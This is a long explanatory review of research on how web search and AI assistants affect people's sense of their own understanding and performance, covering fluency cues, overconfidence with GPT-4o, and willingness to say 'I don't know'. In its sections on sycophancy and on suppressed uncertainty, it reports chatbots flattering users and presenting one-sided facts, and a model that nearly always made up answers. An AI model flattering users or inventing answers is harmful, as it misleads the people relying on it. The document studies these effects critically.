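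Eliseev and Marsh propose that the preview makes the full text feel familiar when the reader reaches it a few seconds later. They compare this with an old example from the psychologist Edward Titchener, in which a person glances across a street, gets distracted by a shop window, and then crosses with the odd feeling of having crossed already. Similarly, readers who have seen a sentence about a zipper's slider in the search results may feel that they already knew it when they see it again on the page.

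This explanation does not require people to confuse their own minds with the internet, and it would apply to any source that shows a summary before the details. It does not easily explain everything that Fisher, Goddu and Keil found, because a search that returns nothing gives no preview of an answer, and familiarity with a page about zippers should not make anyone feel better informed about tornadoes. There is probably more than one cause. Lew and Flanagin (2024) mention another possibility from earlier research, people's familiarity with the device they search on.

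*Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation by Eliseev (2022), supports the idea that the details of the search matter more than the act of searching. Its nine experiments covered explanations, translations and the definitions of words. Searching raised people's confidence when it felt easy, as with explanations, and lowered it when it felt awkward, as with translations and word-search puzzles. A tool that returns information quickly may also fail to produce this boost. In *Mind or Machine?*, a conversational agent did not raise people's cognitive self-esteem as a search engine did.

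### Learning less without noticing

People can also overestimate themselves without becoming more confident, if they learn less than they think. In five experiments reported in *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021), people studied for a quiz. Some searched online for the material, while others read the same information without having to search for it. Everyone then took the quiz without the internet.

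The searchers did worse than the readers, yet they were at least as confident that they had mastered the material, and sometimes more so. KQED reports that the researchers checked whether the searchers had found poorer information, and that it was the same information the readers had. The searchers' worse performance may be surprising, since one might expect the effort of searching to help people remember what they found.

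This design addresses a weakness in the 2015 experiments by measuring both what people believe they have learned and what they can recall. The searchers did not notice how much less they had learned. The comparison with direct reading also rules out the objection about hard questions, because the readers did not have to struggle with anything unaided before judging their learning.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that searching reminds people that they can find the information again, so they make less effort to store it. Their confidence stays high because they count what they can retrieve from the internet as something they remember. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that choosing search terms and scanning links leaves people with less attention for the text. Eliseev found that searching for explanations did not help people learn, and could harm learning when it interrupted them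 as they took in the material. But distraction doesn't explain why the searchers remained so confident. They may not have noticed that they were distracted, or they may have judged their learning by how easily they found the page.

### How well the findings hold up

Other researchers have reproduced the general pattern several times, though some attempts failed and the studies did not all measure the same judgement. Mattes and Pieschl had 166 people write explanations, some with the internet and some without, using questions introduced by Fisher, Goddu and Keil. Two people marked each answer without knowing how the writer had produced it. Before writing, participants overestimated the quality of their answers by an average of 0.60 points when they could use the internet and 0.25 when they could not, on a scale that went up to 7.

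The difference is 0.19 standard deviations, about a third of the effect Pieschl had found a year earlier. It was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. It also concerns a different belief, because people in the internet condition were judging an answer they would write with the internet open. They overestimated their assisted performance, but might have been realistic about what they could explain alone. The same limitation applies to a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues, which Mattes and Pieschl cite as further support because people judged their answers to factual questions less accurately when they had used the internet.

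Some of the overestimation came from uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. When Mattes and Pieschl showed people the marking scheme, they judged their answers more accurately, although the answers were no better. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had found something similar with a question about zippers, where clearer wording removed part of the drop in people's ratings. Studies of search that ask loosely worded questions may therefore measure people's different ideas of what counts as an explanation, as well as mistaken beliefs about their own knowledge.

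Online experiments have a further weakness, because people in the group without internet access can cheat. In Mattes and Pieschl's study, about half of the participants recorded their screens. The recordings showed that six people had ignored the instructions about using the internet and seven had gone online before predicting how well they would do. The researchers removed them but could not check the participants who had not recorded their screens. Secret searching makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide a real effect.

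Not every study has found this effect. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, confirmed that searching for one thing makes people more likely to search for the next, but found no conclusive evidence that it changed how they judged their own knowledge. *Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026) reported four more experiments. It again found that searching leads to more searching, but found no sign that this happens because people lose confidence in what they know. People can evidently keep turning to a search engine without thinking less of their own knowledge, so the habit alone is weak evidence of how they rate it.

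Gong and Yang (2024) found in their meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, that relying on the internet instead of memory is associated with cognitive self-esteem. People who already knew more were less susceptible to the effects of internet use. Most of this research concerns memory, so it only indirectly supports the claim that searching distorts people's view of themselves.

A well-known failed replication in this area concerns a different claim, that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported this in 2011. After such questions, people took longer to name the colour of a word if it related to computers, such as "Google" or "browser", supposedly because its meaning distracted them. Researchers call this the "Google Stroop effect", after the Stroop test, in which people name the colours of words. A large replication project failed to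 find the effect in 2018. Sparrow objected that the project had repeated words too often and used outdated ones, since the original list included names such as Altavista and Netscape.

In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop”*, Hesselmann (2020) addressed those objections by using up-to-date words and showing each only once. Among the 89 people in the analysis, average response times after hard questions were almost identical for computer words (821 ms) and other words (825 ms). The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. This is good evidence against the idea that a hard question automatically brings the internet to mind. Nobody in the experiment searched for anything or rated their own knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether people who search mistake what they find for what they know.

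## Feeling that one understands after an AI explanation

Someone who uses a search engine to find out how vaccines work has to choose links, skim pages and fit the pieces together. An AI assistant does that work and returns a few clear paragraphs that answer the question directly. The worry is that this makes people feel they understand more than they do. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People judge how well they understand something partly by cues, such as how easily an explanation reads and how little effort it takes.
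2. Assistants strengthen those cues.
3. Assistants strengthen the cues more than they improve understanding.
4. People seldom do anything in ordinary use that would show them the gap.

All four conditions have to hold for assistants to leave people with a lasting overestimate of their understanding. A reader's confidence is accurate if an explanation feels clear because she has learned a lot from it. If she overestimates what she has learned but has to explain it to someone else, she will soon find out. Before anyone used an AI assistant, psychologists already had good evidence that people rely on cues such as how clear an explanation feels. The evidence for the rest of the argument is newer and much more limited.

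### Fluency and effort as cues

People can't inspect their memory to see how much they have learned, so they infer it from how the learning went. Psychologists call these estimates judgements of learning. One cue is fluency, or how easy the material is to take in. Familiar subjects are usually easy to read about, so ease is a reasonable sign of knowledge, but it misleads people when it comes from something else, such as good writing or a polished speaker. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a smooth lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the awkward lecturer expected to remember less but remembered just as much.

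Effort is another cue. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose that learners take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, and that this affects how they choose to study. A student who finds testing herself hard might go back to rereading her notes, which is easier but teaches her less.

Deslauriers and colleagues tested how far such cues can mislead people, with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. One group had a lecture on static equilibrium and an active class on fluids, and the other group had the reverse. Everyone got the same handouts, problems and worked solutions. In the lecture, the instructor went through each solution while students filled it in. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before they saw the solution. After each class, students rated their agreement with the statement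 "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then answered 12 multiple-choice questions.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 found the active class more disjointed than the lecture, and most also described feeling frustrated and confused. Struggling with problems they could not yet solve helped them learn, but it made them feel that they were failing to.

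The classes differed in both fluency and effort, so this result can't show which misled the students more. Students who considered the instructor effective also rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher than those who did not. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the effectiveness rating as a measure of fluency, because students in interviews took "effective" to mean clear and well organised. But anyone who feels they have learned a lot has a reason to call the teacher effective, so the correlation is weak evidence that fluency caused the feeling.

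Among students who already knew more physics, the feeling of having learned matched test scores more closely. Beginners seem to rely more on misleading cues. This smaller finding may matter more for assistants, because people often ask them about subjects in which they are beginners.

Students do not always feel they learn less in harder classes. A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* agrees with the Harvard result: 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may judge their own learning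 better. The cues clearly influence many learners, but how much they mislead depends on the learner and the subject.

### Whether assistants make the cues stronger

It is fairly clear that assistants reduce effort. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, asked 91 university students to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a problem, using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and gave weaker justifications for their conclusions. The model is now very old, but newer ones presumably require even less effort.

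Fluency is harder to study because an assistant's answers differ from other sources in many ways at once. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely became more confident even when some of its advice was wrong. The researchers suspect that fluent, coherent and seemingly complete answers were responsible, but they could not test this because they did not vary how fluent the answers were.

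Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, varied how much of an AI assistant's reasoning people could see. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer, and some products show users the trace or a summary of it. With the assistant's help, 559 people solved ten logic problems modelled on the American law school entrance test. One group saw only the assistant's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full trace and could then press a button to see the answer. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved correctly with the AI.

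| What people saw | Problems solved (of 10) | Own estimate | Overestimation | Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | Appeal of the assistant (−3 to 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 | 0.73 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 | 1.31 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 | 1.32 |

In this experiment, people who saw the assistant's reasoning trusted it more and found it more interesting and exciting to use than people who saw only its answers. The two groups' estimates of their own scores hardly differed, and the people who saw reasoning did not report a lighter workload.

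The group with full traces overestimated most because it solved fewer problems and did not notice. The length of the traces may not have caused this, because they came from a different model. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other two groups, but its full traces are not available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third. They chose problems on which each model got five out of ten right, but the models' explanations may still have differed in helpfulness. Comparing only the two groups that used GPT-5 avoids this problem, and there the summaries made no significant difference to scores, estimates or overestimation.

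Fernandes and colleagues still think fluency contributes to overestimation. People who found the assistant more appealing overestimated themselves more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. But appeal is an indirect measure of fluency, and people may instead find an assistant appealing because they think they are doing well. Since all participants had an assistant and were asked about their assisted performance, the experiment can't show whether having one makes people feel that they understand logic better.

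Unlike a printed page, an assistant can also tell users that they are right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four language models and four political topics such as gun control. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agreed with people and validated their views, made them more certain of their opinions. They also became more likely to see themselves as better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence. People considered these chatbots unbiased but saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

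Rathje and colleagues attribute the added certainty to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, so praise was probably not the main reason for it. They find that validation mostly explained why people enjoyed the conversations. Someone who hears five good arguments for her view and none against it has a reason to become more certain, but she would be less certain if she knew how the chatbot had selected them.

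*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three more experiments, with 2,405 participants, on interpersonal conflicts. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI left users more convinced that they were in the right. The paper also reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

These experiments measured people's certainty about their opinions and conduct, and how they rated themselves in general. Believing that one is smarter than average is very different from believing that one can explain how vaccines work. But sycophancy could also affect a learner directly. If the parent types her own account of how vaccines work and asks whether it is right, an assistant that corrects her mistakes gives her one of the best available checks on her understanding, while one that calls a muddled account excellent makes her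 overconfident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example about films. A sycophantic assistant is likely to agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter, so its agreement is very little evidence that the user is right.

### The same text in a chatbot and on a page

Even strong cues would do no harm if actual understanding rose to match them. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) tested this most directly. The researchers gave 102 university students four questions of the kind Rozenblit and Keil had used, such as how zippers work. They had used ChatGPT to write a detailed explanation for each question in advance. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on screen without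 being told where they came from, and a third got nothing to read.

The students then predicted, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, wrote their explanations, and rated them. Ratings generally fell, as they usually do in such experiments, but they fell most in the chatbot group. The fall there was 0.54 points larger than among students who had read the same text without a chatbot, and 0.90 points larger than among those who had read nothing. The chatbot therefore accounted for more than half of the 0.90-point difference, and reading the text accounted for the other 0.36 points or so.

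*Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds a measure that doesn't rely on the students' self-assessment. Assessors judged the chatbot group's written explanations less accurate than the text group's. The chatbot group's explanations were also shorter.

A larger fall can come from a more confident prediction or from a lower rating afterwards, and the accuracy scores suggest that lower ratings played a part. If the chatbot users had learned less, they would have written worse explanations and rated them lower, even if they had predicted no higher ratings than the text readers did. They would still have overestimated themselves, like the search engine users in the experiments by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo.

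The text group had read the same account of zippers as the chatbot group, so reading a good account can't easily explain why the chatbot group's ratings fell further. It could explain some of the difference from the group that read nothing, because people who have just read a good account may find their own attempt poor beside it and lower their second rating.

It is less clear why students learned less from the same words in a chat window. They may have read less carefully because they expected they could ask again. Typing a question and waiting for a reply may have distracted them. Or they may have relaxed because they knew ChatGPT had written the text and trusted it, whereas the other readers did not know the source. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, which would call for different remedies.

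The experiment was also small, with 102 students in three groups, so probably about 34 in each. The difference between the chatbot and text groups was 0.54 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point. The comparison with the group that read nothing is statistically stronger, but it mostly shows that people who get an explanation overrate how much they learned from it.

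The chatbot also wasn't quite like the assistants people normally use, because it returned fixed texts and couldn't adapt an explanation to what a student already knew. This made the comparison fair but left out the feature most likely to help someone learn. A student who can't see why the teeth of a zipper stay together could ask a normal assistant about exactly that, and might end up understanding zippers better than someone with only the printed text. She might also just get a second answer that reads as smoothly as the first without improving her understanding.

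### AI summaries and web searches

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports a much larger set of seven experiments, in which 10,462 people could use the tools more naturally. In most of them, people learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned.

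*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) includes measures of felt understanding, on which people who used AI summaries reported learning fewer new things, putting less thought into their advice, and feeling less ownership of it. On measures that come closer to demonstrated understanding, the AI users' advice was shorter, contained fewer facts, and varied less from writer to writer. In one experiment, 1,501 readers rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the subject. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (infoDOCKET, 2025) reports that these readers found the AI users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

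The two groups might have come across different information, so Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked web pages or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw its standard results and others saw its AI Overview, a summary that appears above the links. The AI groups did worse in both experiments.

This is good evidence that people learn less from a ready-made summary, but it counts against the idea that they don't notice. The AI users felt that they had learned less, and their advice was poorer. The easier method felt less instructive here, unlike in the Harvard experiment, where the easier class felt more instructive. This may be because people judged their learning by how much they had read or how long they had spent.

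The AI users may still have overestimated how much they had learned, because their feeling of having learned could have fallen less than their actual learning. Melumad and Yun did not measure the two on a common scale, so we can't tell from their results. Advice to a friend is also an imprecise test of understanding. Someone who understands gardening may write a short, generic text because they don't want to write more, especially when the pay is the same either way. None of the reported measures required people to explain why a method works or to handle a new case, such as what to plant in a garden that gets no sun.

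Other research suggests that assistants can improve people's knowledge, which would justify some extra confidence. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials, with 955 students, of personalised study aids built on language models. Students who used the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on knowledge tests than those who did not. The results varied so widely that a new trial could plausibly find substantial harm or a very large benefit, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses, all from 2025, that also found generally positive effects on learning, with important caveats.

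Some individual studies have found the opposite. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and the ChatGPT users scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement than before but did worse on tests than a control group. This is the kind of mismatch the argument predicts, although feeling engaged is not the same as feeling that one understands.

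Few studies of learning with AI compare test scores with people's own estimates of them. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviewed 60 studies and found one that measured how accurately learners judged themselves, and it used a diagnostic feedback system instead of generative AI. Research on harms has a similar weakness. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers. The 21 about AI relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

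This evidence suggests that assistants can make people feel they understand more than they have learned, but not that they generally do. The Chilean experiment is the best evidence that they can, and it needs a larger replication. Melumad and Yun's results suggest that many users will partly adjust their sense of understanding for how little work they have done.

### What would reveal the gap

In Aslanov and Felmer's experiment, students lowered their ratings because the researchers made them write an explanation. Outside a laboratory, someone who has read an assistant's answer doesn't have to explain it. If a neighbour later asks the parent why the flu vaccine changes every year, she can ask the assistant on her phone. The neighbour's question could have shown her that she didn't understand, but she gets another clear paragraph instead, and perhaps a stronger feeling that she knows about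 vaccines.

A web search can incidentally reveal gaps in readers' understanding, such as when two pages contradict each other or one uses a term they can't define. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* notes that an assistant's integrated answer may cut short this browsing and comparing. Providing links may not be enough to restore it. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that supplied live web links with its summaries. Once people had a summary, they were not motivated to look at the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary search.

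A short summary could also hide gaps in a reader's understanding by keeping her thinking general. Meyers and colleagues mention research suggesting that people rate their knowledge of an object higher when they think of it abstractly, probably because the missing details are harder to notice. A reader can easily agree that vaccines train the immune system, but she is more likely to discover what she doesn't know when she has to say which cells do what.

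Some users work out their own answer and compare it with the assistant's. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, 21% of people who saw full traces and 29% of those who saw summaries reported doing this, while 35% and 28%, respectively, reported mainly taking their answers from the assistant. The experiment had encouraged people to use their own reasoning, so the share who check may be lower when someone just wants a quick answer.

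People's reports of how carefully they monitor their own thinking are also a poor guide to how accurately they judge their performance. Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about how they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while working with AI. Those who reported doing more of this overestimated their task scores slightly more, with correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18. Confident people may rate themselves highly on everything, including self-monitoring.

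Ordinary life often does test people's understanding. Students sit exams without an assistant, and a nurse who has misunderstood a procedure may have to carry it out in front of a colleague. But these tests can come late. Barcaui's students could have gone on believing for 45 days that they remembered the material. Practical success can also mislead. A programmer whose AI-written code runs learns that it works, but learns little about whether he could find the fault if it stopped working.

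Teachers can help students discover gaps in their understanding sooner. *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*, a review, found that AI tools can help students plan and monitor their learning, most clearly when instructors train students or give them prompts for specific tasks. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam in courses that use active learning, so that students can compare how much they have learned with how much they feel they have. They also tried a 20-minute talk near the start of a course about how fluent teaching can mislead people. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt better about the effectiveness of active learning, but there was no comparison group, and many might have changed their minds without the talk. People who use an assistant on their own have no teacher to arrange such an exam or talk.

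The claim that ordinary use seldom exposes the gap between felt and actual understanding is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about how people use assistants than on observation. Experiments on understanding usually test participants directly, so they can't show how often people's understanding would be tested in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people for weeks and record when they explained something unaided, got it wrong, and found out.

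### Understanding the assistant itself

People can also misjudge how well they understand the assistant itself. A parent may know a lot about vaccines but have no idea how the assistant produced its answer about them. A version of the illusion of explanatory depth also arises in explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. A man who learns why a bank's system turned down his loan may feel that he knows how the system makes decisions generally, though he has seen the reasons for only one.

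The classic procedure, in which people rate their understanding before and after trying to explain something, can also reveal this illusion. In an experiment by Verheyen at Erasmus University Rotterdam, students rated their understanding of ChatGPT lower after trying to explain how it works. Because a single rating can't reveal the illusion, the higher ratings in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* don't show whether readers could say what the systems would do.

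*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanations helps people predict its answers. People saw a model's answer to a question and had to predict how it would answer an altered version. Those who also read the model's explanation were more confident and more accurate. Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. The explanations weakened that tendency, especially when the first answer had been wrong.

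This gain in understanding is real but limited. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down can differ from the computation that produced its answer. A user can therefore follow every step of the written reasoning and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

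## Confidence in answers reached with an assistant

Someone who answers questions with an assistant can be confident that the answers are right without believing that she understands them. If she copies every answer, her score is the assistant's score, and her confidence should match how often the assistant is right. If she changes some answers, her score also depends on whether her changes are improvements. She may therefore be overconfident because she overrates the assistant or her own judgement, and we can't tell which from the gap between her confidence and her score alone.

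### Law-school problems with GPT-4o

The best-known measurements of this belief come from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), some of whom later ran the experiment on reasoning traces. In the paper's first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test. Each problem appeared beside a chat window for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and people had to send at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, and at the end they guessed how many problems they had solved with the AI.

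On average, participants using GPT-4o solved 12.98 problems and thought they had solved 16.50. Nobody solved more than 16, so the average guess was higher than the best score. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than participants did with its help. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.45.

People also had little idea which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. The mean AUC was .62. AUC is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so .5 is no better than guessing. Of the 246 people, 36 either did no better than guessing or tended to be more confident in their wrong answers.

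Of the participants, 59% said they relied heavily on the chatbot and pasted in questions without examining the answers, while 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question.

The second study suggests that GPT-4o did not make people overconfident. This time the researchers recruited 250 people to use GPT-4o and 250 to work unaided, and promised both groups a 50 pence bonus for a guess close to their real score. They analysed data from 452 of the 500.

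| Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Own guess | Overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, with GPT-4o | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with GPT-4o | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, unaided | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, using GPT-4o raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of their scores by 3.5. People with and without the assistant both overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, and the two groups were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with mean AUCs of .62 and .61.

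The first study had seemed to show a larger effect. When Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with the earlier unaided sample, their statistical model estimated that the AI users' bias was about twice as large. The second study makes a fairer comparison, because both of its groups came from the same recruitment and had the same reason to guess accurately. But the researchers excluded 43 people from the unaided group and only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. This would make the assistant look worse by comparison if the hasty people judged their own performance less accurately than the rest, and better if they judged it more accurately.

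### Overrating the model

People in these studies also guessed how many problems GPT-4o would solve on its own, though coverage usually describes the error as people misjudging themselves. In the first study, their average guess was 16.54 before they began and 17.74 afterwards, which was about four more than GPT-4o's real score. A few people evidently typed numbers above 20, because the answers vary more than a 20-point scale allows. This hardly changes the result, since the 81 people in the two score groups without such extreme variation averaged about 17.8.

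Participants correctly thought that GPT-4o would do slightly better alone than with them, but they overestimated how well it would do. Someone who believes the model gets 17 or 18 problems right, and who copies most of its answers, will naturally guess that she scored 16 or 17, even if she has a modest view of her own logic. The participants' view of their own logic was fairly modest, as they put their unaided score at only 11.6. Much of the overestimation of their own scores may therefore have come from misplaced trust in the model.

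The unaided group overestimated just as much with no model to trust, which complicates this explanation. Wrong options on this kind of test are written to look plausible, and a person who can't see the flaw in her own reasoning probably won't see it in GPT-4o's either. People could therefore overrate both the model and themselves because they have trouble recognising a bad argument. The studies did not vary how accurate the model was or what people believed about it, so they can't show how much each contributed.

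Whatever causes the overestimation, a more accurate model could remove it without improving users' understanding. Suppose GPT-4o had solved 18 of the 20 problems and people had copied its answers as readily as before. They would have scored close to 18, so a guess of 17 would have been a slight underestimate, but their grasp of logic would have been the same. Today's leading models make far fewer mistakes on such problems than GPT-4o did. How much people overestimate their assisted performance therefore depends partly on how the model's accuracy on a particular set of questions compares with its reputation.

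### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most, while the best performers tended to underestimate themselves. They explained this pattern, now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, by arguing that people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's announcement that the effect "vanishes" with AI.

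The scores in the first study don't clearly support this. The 110 people with the lowest scores solved 10.8 problems on average and overestimated their scores by 4.5, while the 22 with the highest scores solved 16 and overestimated by 1.7. The lowest scorers also overestimated most in the second study, with and without GPT-4o.

The claim that the effect vanished depends on a more specific definition. In the statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues used, each person has a level of skill, θ. The chance of solving a problem is Φ(θ), where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The share of problems a person thinks she has solved is

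Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The bias b raises everyone's guesses, and σ describes how loosely guesses follow skill. When σ is 1, guesses rise and fall fully with skill. When σ is larger, guesses bunch towards half marks, so weak performers guess too high and strong performers guess too low. Fernandes and colleagues count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

For the earlier unaided sample, the estimates were 0.23 for b and 1.78 for σ. At these values, a person who solves 7 problems would guess about 9.3, and one who solves 16 would guess about 14.5. For people using GPT-4o, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, so people with the same two scores would guess about 10.5 and 18. The weaker performer still overestimates more, but the stronger performer no longer underestimates. The second study gave a similar result, with σ at 1.13 for the AI group and 1.53 for the unaided group.

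Researchers have also long argued about whether the original effect is a statistical artefact. Test scores depend partly on luck, so people who guess their score from their usual ability will look overconfident if bad luck put them at the bottom and modest if good luck put them at the top. Together with a general tendency to rate oneself highly, this can produce much of the classic pattern even if weak and strong performers judge their own ability equally well. Large replications have confirmed that the pattern exists, but replication alone doesn't show what causes it. Fernandes and colleagues designed their model to reduce this problem by estimating skill separately from the score.

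A simpler reason for caution is that using the same assistant made people's scores much more alike. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16. When GPT-4o supplies most of the answers, a person's score depends less on how well she reasons and more on how faithfully she copies. Finding no link between poor reasoning and poor self-knowledge is not very informative when the scores barely measure reasoning. The researchers suggest that AI may have brought people to a similar level of skill while leaving them all unaware of how well they were doing.

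The evidence is weaker for the claim that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which Welsch calls surprising. Participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. But the correlations were only .21 and .20 in the two studies, so self-rated technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. For self-rated practical skill in using AI, the correlations were .05 and .09, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody tested participants' knowledge of AI, so the result may only mean that people who rate themselves highly on one thing also do so on another.

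Koch uses these findings to argue against the popular idea that AI simply pushes people further up a "Dunning-Kruger curve", and proposes "metacognitive decoupling" instead. On this account, an assistant improves people's work far more than their understanding. People then judge themselves by that work, so their confidence becomes a worse guide to their competence, or at least no better.

The second study fits one part of this account very well, since people's guesses rose almost exactly as much as their scores. But people judging their assisted performance should raise their guesses when their scores go up. A study would show the harmful kind of decoupling only if people also raised their opinion of their own understanding and a test without the assistant showed that this was unwarranted. Fernandes and colleagues gave no such test, so their studies are compatible with Koch's proposal but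 don't confirm it.

### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

Confidence also determines whether people answer at all. Suspending judgement, or declining to answer because one does not know, protects people from acting on a bad guess and lets others know to look elsewhere. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether an assistant makes people less willing to suspend judgement.

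Each participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online because they expected a language model to make up an answer. Some participants could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always made up an answer.

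In study 1a, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so study 1b replaced it with answers recorded from the first study. In study 1b, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or any payment for accuracy, confidence averaged 29.6 and people got 28% of the questions right, so they were well calibrated as a group. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and they got 10% right. Some of the difference could be due to low ratings from people who declined to answer. But even if all those ratings were zero, the unaided group's average for the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

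The last three studies also varied whether accuracy affected people's pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, these participants saw a reminder of the payments at every question. Study 4 kept the reminders and also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as a search engine may show an AI summary the user didn't request.

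| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI somewhat more careful. In study 3, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and they got more answers right. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to decline less strongly when AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. In study 4, unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice people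 chose to see.

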